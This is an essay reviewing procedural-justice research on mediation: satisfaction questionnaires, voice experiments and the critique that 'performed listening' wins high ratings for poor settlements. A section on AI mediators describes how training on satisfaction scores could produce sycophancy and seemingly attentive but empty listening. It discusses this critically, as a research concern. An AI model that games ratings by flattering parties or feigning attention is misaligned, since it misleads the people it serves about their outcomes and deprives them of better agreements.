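# Participant satisfaction, procedural justice and the quality of outcomes in human and AI mediation

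## Satisfaction, fair treatment and good outcomes as three separate measures

In mediation, a neutral third party helps people settle a dispute but cannot impose a result. Courts send lawsuits, divorces and foreclosures to mediation, businesses use it to avoid litigation, and researchers have begun testing AI systems as mediators. People who run mediation programs often assess their mediators by giving the parties a questionnaire at the end.

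A questionnaire given after mediation can record whether people were satisfied and whether they think the mediator treated them fairly. It can't establish whether they reached a good agreement, which the parties may be badly placed to judge. People also tend to accept an outcome more readily and rate it more highly when they judge the process fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. A party may therefore be satisfied with a poor settlement because the process seemed fair. This matters more with an AI mediator because developers can use satisfaction scores to shape its behavior, and it might learn to seem attentive without getting anyone a better agreement.

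### Kinds of fairness

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on fairness at work. According to Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012), hundreds of studies in that field show that people judge whether something was fair separately from whether it went their way.

Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome itself. In an influential 1965 account, J. Stacy Adams argued that people compare their ratio of rewards to contributions with somebody else's, so a worker who puts in twice a colleague's hours expects about twice the pay. Equal shares can also seem fair when the goal is group harmony, as can shares based on need when the goal is personal welfare.

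Procedural justice is how fair people judge the process behind a decision or agreement, apart from what they received. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this line of research in the 1970s by pointing out that disputants judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. A central element is voice, the chance to state one's views before or after a decision, whether or not they affect it. Thibaut and Walker had in mind people speaking to influence the result, and the wider sense came later. Gerald Leventhal added further rules in 1980, including consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy and a way to correct mistakes.

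Interactional justice is how fairly an authority deals with people personally while carrying out a procedure. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag introduced the term in 1986 in a study of recruitment, and Jerald Greenberg later divided the concept into interpersonal justice (respect and propriety) and informational justice (honest, adequate explanations). A judge can run a fair procedure, giving both sides equal time and applying the same rule to each, and still do badly on interpersonal justice by sneering at one of them.

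People's answers about these categories overlap. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a review that pooled 183 studies, found that the kinds of justice were moderately to highly related, though each still added to the prediction of overall perceived fairness. On the scales that Colquitt developed, distributive and procedural judgments typically correlate in the .50s, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who call the procedure fair will therefore often call the outcome fair too, and an evaluator cannot tell from the correlation alone which opinion produced the other. Work on courts and mediation usually counts good treatment as part of procedural justice. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, for example, identifies voice and dignified, respectful treatment as two especially important influences on whether people think a process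 is fair.

### Mediators and arbitrators

An arbitrator hears both sides and decides. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that administers both arbitration and mediation, describes arbitration as ending in a binding decision, and neither party can withdraw from it alone. In mediation under WIPO's rules, either party can leave at any time after the first meeting. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act* includes the drafters' notes on the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law for American states. According to these notes, the drafters replaced "conducted" with "assistance" in the definition of mediation to emphasize that a mediator has no authority to issue a decision.

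Thibaut and Walker described such differences in terms of process control, which is influence over the presentation of evidence and arguments, and decision control, which is the power to shape the result directly. In MacCoun's account of their scheme, people who bargain without help keep both kinds of control. In mediation they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an idealized adversarial trial they run their own case and somebody else decides it. Ordinary arbitration is similar to a trial in this respect. Some procedures are hybrids, such as the non-binding arbitration that New Jersey's courts introduced in the 1980s for smaller car-accident cases, in which a litigant could reject the award and ask for a trial.

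A losing party in arbitration may get an outcome it would never have agreed to, whereas parties in mediation have decision control, so each presumably prefers any settlement they reach to walking away. Requiring their consent rules out the worst results for the parties themselves. But there may be many agreements that both sides prefer to walking away, some much better than others, and consent does little to select among them.

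### What the questionnaires ask about

The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Mediation Services Evaluation* (2009) is a one-page form with most answers on a five-point scale. Parties rate how fair the process was, how far they could express their views, how well the mediator understood them, how neutral and respectful the mediator was, and how much pressure they felt to settle quickly. They also rate their satisfaction with the process and with the outcome separately, which is good practice because a single question about satisfaction would not distinguish the two.

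Other forms focus more on the process. Litigants who complete the New Jersey Courts' *Statewide Mediation Program Litigant Questionnaire* (2011) agree or disagree with ten statements on topics such as the mediator's impartiality, the opportunity to convey their positions, and whether mediation saved them time and money. They also report whether the case settled, but no item concerns the terms of the settlement.

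A process rating is a party's answer to a question about fairness, respect, being heard or satisfaction with the procedure. Some of these questions are hard for a party to answer accurately. For example, a form from the University of Missouri–Kansas City (UMKC) has parties rate, from 1 to 5, the statement "The mediator listened carefully and understood what I said". A party can see whether a mediator nods, paraphrases and sympathizes, but it is much harder to tell whether the mediator understood and acted on that understanding. In performed listening, the mediator shows signs of attention, such as paraphrase and sympathy, but nothing the party said changes the proposal. A mediator who was good at this could get top marks on nearly every process item above.

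Participants can be satisfied with a mediation outcome they consider unfair. *Model Mediation Surveys Are Now Available* (Shack, 2016) describes a field test of the common question "Was the outcome of the mediation fair?" for a set of model court surveys. The surveys' designers worked with Resolution Systems Institute, an organization that supports court mediation programs, and a section of the American Bar Association. Some had expected the question to be useless because nobody would sign an agreement they thought unfair. Some participants did sign such agreements, but they were not upset about the outcome. They saw it as the best they could get and were satisfied. The designers deleted the question because it did not give them the information they wanted. Their decision is understandable, but the answers to that question were about the closest thing in the survey to a complaint about the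 result.

### The Subjective Value Inventory

Negotiation researchers have a more careful instrument. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, began by asking 103 students, community members and professional negotiators to list what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. They coded the answers into 20 categories, had negotiation theorists sort these into groups, and then tested more than sixty draft questions on business students. Sixteen questions survived, each with a seven-point scale, in four parts:

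- Feelings about the terms: satisfaction with one's own result and with the balance between the two sides, whether one felt one had "lost", and whether the terms fit some objective standard such as precedent or industry practice.
- Feelings about the self: whether one lost face, kept to one's principles, behaved appropriately, and came out feeling more or less competent.
- Feelings about the process: whether the other side listened and took one's wishes into account, whether the process was fair, and how easy it was to reach agreement.
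- Feelings about the relationship: one's impression of the other side, trust in them, satisfaction with the relationship, and whether it has a future.

The questions about listening are about the other negotiator, so anyone using them to rate a mediator has to reword them. The process and relationship scores also correlated at .83 in the student data, so they measure nearly the same thing. Curhan and colleagues treat them as two parts of "rapport" but keep them separate for theoretical reasons.

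To see how scores on the inventory relate to the deal itself, the same researchers had 104 master's students negotiate a fictional transfer of recycling equipment in which every possible term carried points. A student's own points correlated .25 with feelings about the terms, .16 with feelings about the process and .05 with feelings about the relationship. Only the .25 was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it corresponds to about 6 percent of shared variation, so the students had only a limited sense of how well they had done. Near the end of the course, they rated earlier counterparts as possible teammates for a graded exercise. Students who had scored a negotiation higher on the inventory were more eager to team up with that counterpart, while the points they had won made no detectable difference.

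The final questionnaire has no item about effects on outside parties, an omission that matters for mediation. Such effects made up 5.7 percent of everything people listed in the opening study. Listening made up 1.5 percent and has its own item.

### Favorable outcomes and good ones

The points in the recycling exercise measured outcome favorability, which is how much a party got relative to what it wanted. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) separate outcome favorability from procedural fairness but argue that researchers have to study the two together, because the effect of each on people's reactions depends on the level of the other.

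Outcome quality is a separate measure of how good the result is by a standard outside the survey. At least four such standards are in use.

Legal merit is how well the result matches what the facts and the law support. This measure suits arbitration better than mediation, where the parties may legitimately prefer a future business relationship to a correct reading of the contract. Still, a tenant who settles a strong claim for almost nothing has a poor outcome by this standard, even if the mediation was pleasant.

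Joint gains are the total value of an agreement to all parties, measured by each party's own stated priorities. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no change to it would help one party without hurting another. *Mediation with incomplete information* describes the easy case, in which a mediator who knows exactly how each side values every option can calculate the efficient agreements and suggest one. Real mediators have to find out what each side cares about, so listening should help them find better agreements.

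Durability is whether the parties carry out the agreement and the dispute stays settled. Nobody can observe it on the day of the session, when most participants fill in the satisfaction form.

A mediated agreement can also affect people who took no part in the mediation, such as the children in a divorce or the residents downstream in a pollution case. They did not consent to the agreement and are not surveyed about it. They may not even hear about it, since under WIPO's mediation rules, for example, both the existence of a mediation and its outcome are confidential.

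### A refund and an apology

A hypothetical dispute over a faulty product illustrates how the three measures differ. The buyer wants a refund and an apology, and the seller wants to give neither. Each has 100 points to divide between the two issues according to how much they matter. The buyer puts 70 on getting the refund and 30 on the apology, while the seller puts 30 on avoiding the refund and 70 on avoiding the apology. Either issue can be settled halfway, for example with half the money back or a private note of regret instead of a full apology.

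If the buyer gets a share *r* of the refund and a share *a* of the apology, each between 0 and 1, the buyer scores 70*r* + 30*a* and the seller scores 30(1 − *r*) + 70(1 − *a*). The sum is 100 + 40*r* − 40*a*. The total rises as the buyer gets more of the refund, which matters more to the buyer than to the seller, and falls as the buyer gets more of the apology, which matters more to the seller.

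| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the refund, half an apology | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Full refund, no apology | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Full refund, full apology | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No refund, full apology | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The third row is the best possible outcome for the buyer, but its joint gains are no higher than those of the even split. The trade leaves each party 20 points better off than the split, so choosing between the first two rows doesn't require adding one person's points to another's, which some might object to.

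Suppose a warm mediator steers the parties to the split and gets an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, while a brisk one steers them to the trade and gets 4.1. These ratings are also invented, and real warm mediators may well find better trades than brisk ones. But given these ratings, a program that chose its mediators by survey would keep the one who produced the worse agreement. The parties would be unlikely to correct the mistake, because each pair sees only its own deal and, as Curhan and colleagues observe, a negotiator outside a classroom exercise rarely learns what the best deal acceptable to the other side would have been.

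The trade does better on joint gains, which is one of the four standards. Other customers might have been better off with the full apology if it had been a public admission that the product was dangerous.

### How ratings shape an AI mediator

Suppose the two mediators are versions of the same program. The simplest way for a company to use ratings is to try both versions on its users and keep the one with the higher score, here the one that splits everything down the middle. Ratings can also guide edits to the prompt, the written instructions an AI system receives before a conversation starts. An engineer reads the low-scoring sessions, adds a line telling the system to acknowledge feelings before it proposes terms, and keeps the line if scores go up. The most thorough method is to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and use its predictions to train the mediator. This training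 makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, over far more rounds than people could rate by hand. If people give higher marks to a system that sides with them, the result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A developer who wanted the refund trade would need to score the agreement as well as the conversation, and would have to ask both parties for their priorities to do so.

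## Why being heard raises ratings: the main theories and the manipulation objection

A mediator trained on satisfaction ratings will learn to do whatever raises them, so it matters why a chance to speak raises them. Psychologists have offered three main explanations, which differ mainly over cases where speaking has no chance of changing the result, such as when a judge invites comments after making a final decision.

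### Control over the result

Thibaut and Walker thought people want a voice because it helps them get a fair result. Disputants who let a third party decide have given up direct control of the outcome, and their best substitute is control over the evidence and arguments. On this view, people value voice about as much as they expect it to influence the outcome.

Much of the early evidence came from students. MacCoun recounts that Thibaut and Walker asked Americans to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, in descriptions that left out words like "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure, in which an advocate for each side argues before a neutral decider, was the fairest. But in their other experiments, this procedure gave the decider a more slanted selection of the available facts than an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral investigator gathers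 the evidence. Thibaut and Walker later recommended inquisitorial procedures for disputes about truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest, a division that MacCoun finds hard to sustain in practice.

In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, some of the gain in ratings from being heard remained even when people were told plainly that the decision was final. This is hard to explain if voice matters only as a means of influence, because it should then add nothing to ratings once people know they can't affect the result. A defender of that theory could reply that people may overestimate their influence, so that even powerless voice raises ratings through an illusion of control. But telling them the decision is final should dispel most of that illusion.

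Some evidence favors the control theory. Magner, Welker and Johnson (1992), in *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, surveyed 157 production workers to test whether voice raises perceived fairness through control and through a "value-expressive" route, in which people value having their say whatever comes of it. They found the control route but did not confirm the other. But a survey of this size could easily miss a weak effect, and where speaking up sometimes works, it is hard to separate the pleasure of speaking from the hope of getting something. MacCoun concludes that the effect of voice has proved remarkably robust and that the control-based explanation has fared less well.

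### Standing in the group

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the group-value model in 1988. They argued that people look for signs of where they stand because they depend on groups that can also neglect, exploit or exclude them. When an authority hears someone out politely, that person learns that the group sees them as a member worth listening to. In a later version, Tyler and Lind proposed that people look to a procedure for neutrality, a trustworthy third party, and signs of their own standing. Lawyers have also taken up the idea. Sevier's *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2020) revises Thibaut and Walker's theory to take account of relational psychology and the legitimacy of institutions.

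Under the group-value model, voice should raise ratings even if it can't change anything, provided the listener seems to take the speaker seriously, so visible inattention should spoil the effect. MacCoun mentions a Los Angeles case in which city council members ruled against the owner of a strip club after plainly ignoring the owner's lawyer. An appeals court held that citizens had a right to "courteous treatment".

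The effect should also depend on whose regard is at stake, and MacCoun cites considerable evidence that it does. Fair treatment has more influence when people identify strongly with the group, when the authority belongs to it, and when the relationship matters to them. In a project that studied American workers and their supervisors, along with Japanese and Western teachers of English in Japan, treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, while outcome favorability mattered more in conflicts between groups. In a survey of union members, those who thought their supervisors had treated them fairly were generally more willing to accept the supervisors' decisions. The exceptions were members with a strong minority identity who identified only weakly with American society.

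The implications for an AI mediator are unclear. Software is not a member of the litigant's community, so its attention may not indicate anything about the litigant's standing. But a court that assigns the software is an authority, and litigants could take the assignment as a sign of respect or as a sign that no human had time for them.

### A substitute for missing information

Lind later worked with the Dutch psychologist Kees van den Bos on fairness heuristic theory. The theory starts from the idea that social life requires people to give others some control over their future without knowing how those others will use it. Evidence of a fair process and evidence of a fair outcome both reduce this uncertainty, so one can stand in for the other. The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to judge whichever of the two is unclear by the one that is known.

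To judge an outcome, people usually need to compare it with something, such as what others in the same position received. In *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*, van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) found that people rely on the procedure when they lack that comparison. If they were able to speak and somebody seemed to listen, they infer that the result is probably all right. Voice had a weaker effect on participants' judgments once they knew other people's outcomes.

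Fairness heuristic theory therefore predicts that powerless voice should raise ratings a lot when people know little about the outcome or the authority, and much less when they know enough to judge either one directly. MacCoun describes several findings consistent with this, in which voice has less effect on people who already know whether the authority is trustworthy and on people who learn the outcome before they learn about the process. Uncertainty in general also seems to make procedural fairness matter more. In three experiments reported in *Uncertainty management* (van den Bos, 2001), some participants answered two questions about their thoughts and feelings of being uncertain. The fairness of a procedure then had a stronger effect on how they felt about their treatment.

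Most of the direct tests were done in laboratories, and they usually shrank the effect of voice without eliminating it. MacCoun points out that nobody knows how often the special conditions of those experiments occur elsewhere, but he suspects that these conditions are the exception, because many field studies find a fair process effect. That seems right for some of the conditions, such as learning the outcome before the process, but the absence of a benchmark is common in mediation.

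### Settlements without a benchmark

Parties to a mediation may spend a whole day with the mediator and see a great deal of the process. But they often have little idea what a good settlement would look like, especially if the dispute is a one-off and comparable agreements are confidential. An insurer that settles thousands of similar claims knows the going rate, as does a union that can look up what other unions obtained, but someone settling a quarrel with a former business partner usually has no such figure. If fairness heuristic theory is correct, ratings should diverge most from outcome quality when parties have seen much of the process but have little basis for judging the settlement.

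An older theory by the psychologist Robert Folger has the same implication. It predicts that people will be discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. In the dispute over the faulty product, the buyer and seller have no reason to resent the even split if neither thinks of trading the apology for the refund.

A weighted average gives a rough picture of how a benchmark changes ratings. Let *B* be how good the result is by an outside benchmark and *P* how good the process seemed, both out of 10. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party can place on the benchmark, which is higher when the party knows more about comparable settlements. The party's rating of the result is then

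*R* = *wB* + (1 − *w*)*P*.

Suppose the warm mediator who obtained the even split has *B* = 5 and *P* = 9, while the brisk one who found the trade has *B* = 7 and *P* = 6. A well-informed party with *w* = 0.8 rates the trade, which is the better agreement, above the split, 6.8 to 5.8. A party with *w* = 0.2 prefers the split, 8.2 to 6.2. The order flips at *w* = 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they show how insurers' ratings could favor the mediator who found the better agreement, while ratings from people settling the only lawsuit of their lives could favor the other.

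Experience may supply some of the missing benchmark. In a study of tax audits that MacCoun cites, dignified treatment influenced both taxpayers and their professional representatives, but the representatives were more sensitive to the outcome, as one would expect of people who have seen many audits. But the lawyers in the New Jersey arbitration program, like their clients, gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money. Having a lawyer present probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that satisfaction reflects the quality of the deal.

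### The appearance of a hearing

A colleague of MacCoun's once attended a settlement conference where the lawyers worked out terms without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse, because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement.

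This is almost purely performed listening, since the terms were complete before she spoke. The terms may have been good, but critics worry that the same ritual would have helped win acceptance for bad ones. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked how to make clients' meetings with adjusters more formal, in the hope that fewer clients would contest their claims.

The psychologist Ronald Cohen raised this concern in 1985 about employee participation schemes. Cohen argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer can offer employees a limited say to gain their loyalty without giving up much. Cohen later used the term "fabrications of justice" for false beliefs that the beneficiaries of an injustice intentionally lead its victims to hold. Being able to give an opinion makes people less likely to perceive an injustice, as does hearing the decision-maker's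 reasons. Mediators routinely provide both, usually for good reasons. A mediator trained on ratings could encourage a false belief without anyone intending it. This would not strictly meet Cohen's definition, but the lack of intent would not make the party any better off.

Goffman had described something similar in 1952, using the con artist's phrase "cooling the mark out". After taking the victim's money, the con artists help the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman saw the same technique in the complaint departments of shops.

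The psychologist Dennis Fox made the fullest attack on the research itself. In *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, Fox (1999) accused the field of encouraging false consciousness, a Marxist term for mistaken beliefs that work against their holders' interests. He argued that procedures that look fair often aren't, and that even a technically fair procedure may lead to an outcome the rules have settled in advance, so the hearing mainly makes defeat more palatable. He also argued that researchers who find that people care more about procedures than outcomes can slide into saying that this is how people should feel.

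Fox could quote Tyler, the field's leading figure, in support. Tyler and Kathleen McGraw had written in 1986 that people pay little attention to how much they actually influenced decisions. Tyler had also conceded that leaders may find it easier to create perceived fairness than to solve problems. Yet he then suggested that authorities explain their decision-making before the outcome is known, because this would help them gain compliance. Fox thought such advice turned psychology into "a tool for manipulation".

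Fox also draws on Cohen to argue that employees who get a token say in a company often see through it, because they know whose side management is on. People in legal settings generally don't react this way, because the decision-makers appear neutral. A mediator who appears neutral can therefore make an empty hearing more convincing than an obviously partisan listener could. An empty hearing may also have the most effect when the outcome is worst. Across 45 studies, Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that procedural fairness typically had stronger effects when people rated their outcomes low.

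### How much of the objection holds up

Part of Fox's case depends on political views that many readers will reject. Fox is sympathetic to the anarchist view that the rule of law itself creates injustice, and argues that law protects corporate capitalism. It is also risky to tell contented people that they don't know their own interests. Tyler and Gregory Mitchell replied more specifically that a litigant may lose because the case has no merit, in which case there is nothing wrong with accepting the loss. Without an independent measure of the outcome, a researcher can't tell that litigant from one who accepted an unjust defeat.

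MacCoun doubts that Fox's charges are fair to the field as a whole. Psychologists of law have spent much of their effort exposing biased police lineups and coercive interrogations, and procedural justice researchers had repeatedly warned about false consciousness. Many of the best-established findings also come from civil disputes between ordinary people, where neither side represents the system. But MacCoun thinks the field has neglected the darker side of its findings. He calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because the desire for voice and dignity helps a diverse society cooperate but also leaves people open to exploitation by those who control the procedures.

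According to *The Relationship Between Justice and Status in Dispute Resolution*, a post on a blog by dispute-resolution scholars, people of lower or uncertain status are more likely to accept unfair outcomes when the procedure treats them fairly. MacCoun's evidence is less clear-cut. In the studies he reviews, ethnic minorities do not rely more on procedural fairness than other people, and those who identify little with the wider society rely on it less.

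For mediation, it is enough to make a much narrower claim than Fox's, that people can be wrong about whether what they said affected the proposal and whether the proposal was any good. This claim doesn't require a theory of capitalism, and MacCoun argues that researchers can check for such errors without imposing their own idea of justice. They can compare what participants believe about a procedure with how it actually determined the outcome.

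Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choose a procedure they think will get them the best result, but after the outcome they judge it by how it treated them. They regard the later view as better informed, since experience has corrected what they call the myth of self-interest. MacCoun suspects that people are partly adjusting their attitudes to fit what has already happened, and notes that distortion can occur both before and after the outcome. Satisfaction surveys record only the later opinion, so they may be a poor guide for the next pair of disputants, who are still hoping for a good agreement.

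### Being heard as a good in itself

The manipulation objection depends on the assumption that someone who is satisfied after losing has been fooled. The political scientist Robert Lane had already given a reason to doubt this in a 1988 account of procedures in a democracy. He counted dignity among the things people are owed in a fair procedure, whatever else they get from it. A tenant who loses a case before an attentive judge has still been treated decently, and can be glad of that while knowing they lost.

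MacCoun adds that psychologists often see accepting what one cannot change as a sign of mental health. So a high rating after a poor result may reflect a real benefit to the person who gave it. But the manager of a mediation program can still learn little about the settlement from that rating.

Lane's account is more demanding than the bare claim that people like to be heard. It has four classes of procedural goods:

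- Dignity, which includes self-respect, personal control and an understanding of the procedures that decide one's outcome.
- Freedom from heavy costs such as humiliation, painful conflict and more information than a person can handle.
- Regard for the person's own sense of justice and the customs of their group.
- The best available chance of a just outcome.

The last item means that, for Lane, good treatment can be only one of several things a procedure provides, and it can't make up for the procedure being needlessly bad at reaching just results.

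Performed listening supplies some of these goods. A patient, courteous mediator can spare the parties humiliation and keep a painful argument from getting worse, even if nothing the parties say affects the terms. This benefit is real even if the mediator is a program. But the parties gain no control by speaking, and they misunderstand the procedure because they think their statements shape the proposal. A good outcome is also less likely, since a mediator who ignores what the buyer and seller care about will find the refund trade only by luck.

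Self-respect is the hardest to assess. A party who feels respected does feel better, but the feeling may depend on a false belief about what the mediator was doing. One test is to imagine telling the party the truth. A litigant who knew from the start that the decision was final, and was glad to speak anyway, would learn nothing new. The plaintiff in the empty courtroom might also have been content if she only wanted to tell a judge what had happened. If she thought her testimony could change the settlement, she would have reason to be angry, and Lane's argument would be a weak defense of the judge.

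A mediator may take in everything the buyer says and still leave the proposal unchanged, having reasonably concluded that it already suits both sides. This differs from pretending to listen because the mediator would have proposed something else if the buyer had described different priorities. The buyer may not be able to tell the difference from one conversation, since a mediator who was only pretending might nod in the same places and make the same offer.

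## Experiments that vary the chance to speak and hold the outcome fixed

A litigant who speaks up may get a better result because of it, so a high rating could reflect the result rather than the chance to speak. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by fixing the outcome in advance, letting only some participants speak, and comparing the ratings. Since nothing participants say can change the outcome, researchers in many of these experiments are only pretending to listen, and participants have no particular reason to suspect this.

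### Speaking after the decision

In their 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 students the same goal of completing 10 schedules. Some were given no chance to comment on the goal. Others could comment only after the experimenter told them the decision was final. The rest gave their views before the experimenter announced the goal, so they could believe they might influence it. The students rated the fairness of the procedure and of the goal on five-point scales.

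| Average | No voice | Voice after the decision | Voice before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Fairness of the outcome | 2.11 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Performance | 4.67 | 5.85 | 6.58 |

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure 1.27 points higher than students who didn't speak at all. Those who spoke after it rated the procedure 0.72 points higher, about 57 percent of that rise, even though they could no longer change the decision. For ratings of the goal's fairness, the share was 51 percent. Students who spoke early got the same goal as everyone else, so the rest of the rise came from their belief that they might have an effect, not from real influence.

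Lind and colleagues also tested how much of the rise came from feeling in control. If voice works only by giving people that feeling, it should make no difference among students who felt equally in control. The researchers tested this with a statistical method called mediation analysis, which is unrelated to dispute mediation. Perceived control accounted for some but not all of the effect of voice on procedural fairness.

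The 57 percent may still overstate how much people gain from speaking without any hope of influence. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites research in which participants who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect their outcome. The analysis of perceived control partly addresses this, but only as well as survey questions can measure people's sense of control.

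Performance rose too, by 1.18 for voice after the decision and by 1.91 for voice before it. Students who were only being polite to the experimenter might circle a higher number on a form, but they would hardly work harder, so voice changed more than the ratings they gave. It didn't get them a better goal, though, and their extra effort went into meeting a target that somebody else had set. The nearest equivalent in mediation is a party who carries out a settlement more willingly after having a say in it, which would make the agreement more durable without adding to its joint gains.

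### Contestants who all expected to win

Thibaut and Walker's control theory implies that people with a voice should expect better outcomes. Hildreth and colleagues noticed that nobody had tested this directly, by giving people a voice and asking them to predict the result before they learned it. They had 129 students spend five minutes listing uses for a cardboard box, with a $5 prize for each student in the more creative half. An experimenter then said that contestants normally explain why their ideas are creative. Some students got a form for doing this. Others were told that they would skip this step and write about their hometowns instead.

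An experimenter collected the papers, supposedly to grade them, but the researchers picked the winners at random and paid everyone the $5 at the end. Students who had made their case were more confident of winning, by about 0.6 standard deviations, even though their rivals had the same opportunity and half the students had to lose.

People often forget that an advantage they share with their rivals doesn't improve their chances of winning. In an earlier study that Hildreth and colleagues cite, students gave themselves a 70 percent chance of beating a fellow student on a quiz about TV sitcoms and a 6 percent chance on a quiz about Amazonian plants. Similarly, if telling their stories in mediation makes both the buyer and the seller more confident, each may hold out for terms the other won't accept. The cardboard-box experiment involved no bargaining, though, so this is only a guess.

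The students with a voice also rated the procedure as fairer, 6.88 versus 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Their optimism about winning doesn't seem to have been the reason, since expecting to win had a correlation of only .035 with rating the procedure as fair, and a mediation analysis found no sign that one led to the other.

Hildreth and colleagues then ran a larger version with 355 participants, some of whom wrote about their hometowns without hearing that contestants normally explain themselves. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 for people with a voice, 6.28 for people who didn't know that having one was normal, and 6.09 for people who knew they had lost their turn. Feeling valued by the experimenter accounted for part of the gap between the first and last groups. This fits the group-value theory, in which a hearing is a sign of respect. But asking whether the experimenter cares about you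 is close to asking whether you were treated fairly, so the answers would probably correlate highly (.67 here) whichever theory was right.

Winning still affected ratings more than the chance to speak did. Once they knew their results, winners rated the experimenter and the session at 6.17 on average, and losers rated them at 5.51. The average ratings from people who had a chance to speak and those who didn't differed by at most 0.32.

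### Knowing what somebody else received

The contestants had no way of checking their results, because there is no standard rate for a list of uses for a box. Van den Bos and colleagues had found in 1997 that voice has less effect on people who know what someone else received. A 1998 follow-up by van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues found that the procedure still strongly affected how people judged an outcome that was better or worse than they had expected. It had a weaker effect when they could compare their outcome with another person's, whether the two outcomes were the same or different.

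Considerate treatment therefore seems less likely to make an outcome feel fair if people know someone else did better than if they had only hoped to do better themselves. Suppose a tenant hopes for $5,000 from a landlord and settles for $2,000. A considerate mediator may still make the $2,000 seem fair, but that should be harder if the tenant knows that a neighbor with the same complaint got $5,000.

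### How a fair process softens a bad outcome

Other researchers have varied the outcome along with the procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that the two usually interact. When people think the process was unfair, they react much worse to the authority after a bad outcome than after a good one. The gap is smaller when they think the process was fair.

A survey of 229 dental hygienists gives some idea of how much less outcomes matter when the process seems fair. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, asked them to rate on seven-point scales how fairly their dental office rewarded them, how fairly the dentist made decisions, and how committed they felt to the office. The regression results imply that when hygienists rated the decision-making one standard deviation below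 average, each extra point for rewards went with about 0.29 points more commitment. When they rated it one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 0.13. If the relationship is causal, which a survey can't establish, unfair rewards reduce commitment less than half as much when the dentist's decision-making seems fair as when it seems unfair.

In one of the experiments in the review, Schaubroeck and colleagues sent half of the participating employees at a manufacturing plant to workshops in the middle of a year-long pay freeze. These employees got no raise, but they learned that senior managers had tried in good faith to take their concerns into account and had applied the freeze impartially. In this group, employees whom the freeze hurt badly trusted the company about as much as those it hardly affected. Among the other employees, those who suffered greater hardship had less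 trust and commitment.

An experiment by Korsgaard and colleagues comes even closer to performed listening. They studied 109 middle and upper-level managers working on a strategy problem in 20 existing teams. Some team leaders made a show of attention by listening actively, taking notes and rephrasing what people said. The leader's decision then either followed the members' preferences or didn't. These signs of attention increased members' commitment to the decision more when it went against their preferences. Ratings of procedural fairness followed a similar but statistically weaker pattern. A leader can listen sincerely and still disagree, but a leader who had stopped listening could also take notes and rephrase what people said.

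The interaction also appears in behavior. Greenberg paid students for clerical work and measured how much money they took beyond what he owed them. They stole the most when he underpaid them and either set their pay by a dubious method or treated them insensitively.

People with a good outcome sometimes give ratings so close to the top of the scale that a fair process can't raise them any further, but this doesn't seem to explain the interaction in general. In a simulated trial by LaTour, participants who won under an unfair procedure averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one question. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that such high scores were rare, and on another of LaTour's questions the same group averaged only 5.25 and the interaction was still there.

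The review gives good evidence for the direction of the effect but much less for its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to average the results because the studies measured such different things, from job commitment to theft. They also list several studies that found no interaction or the opposite one.

They offer several explanations, and not all of them apply to mediation. People may tolerate a bad result because a fair procedure promises better results next time, but this explanation fits an employee better than two strangers settling their only dispute. A more general explanation is that people look for reasons when something bad or unexpected happens, so a disappointing outcome makes them examine the process more closely. On this account, the party who does badly will think hardest about how the mediator behaved, but that scrutiny won't help them if the mediator's behavior was designed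 to reassure.

### The opposite pattern for self-esteem

A bad outcome can hurt people's view of themselves more when the procedure was fair. Job candidates can blame a biased committee for rejecting them, but if the committee was careful, they have to consider that they may not be good enough.

Brockner and colleagues tested this by asking 240 students to imagine applying for a job. Some read that the hiring committee had used sound interview methods and others that it had used poor ones. With sound methods, self-esteem averaged 4.38 out of 5 after getting the job and 3.28 after a rejection, a gap of 1.10. With poor methods, the averages were 3.77 and 3.51, a gap of 0.26. Compared with poor methods, sound ones raised self-esteem among students who got the job and lowered it somewhat among those who were rejected.

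The remaining students read about a letter that gave the decision either respectfully or disrespectfully. Respect didn't significantly change how much the outcome affected self-esteem, presumably because a respectful letter doesn't show who deserves the job. Rejected candidates' self-esteem averaged 3.40 after a respectful letter and 3.34 after a disrespectful one.

These jobs were imaginary, and few mediators judge anybody's ability. But the Subjective Value Inventory includes a question about whether negotiators came away feeling more or less competent. If the pattern carries over to mediation, a mediator would get a better score on that question from a losing party by being courteous than by accurately explaining why the party's case was weak.

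### When having a say makes things worse

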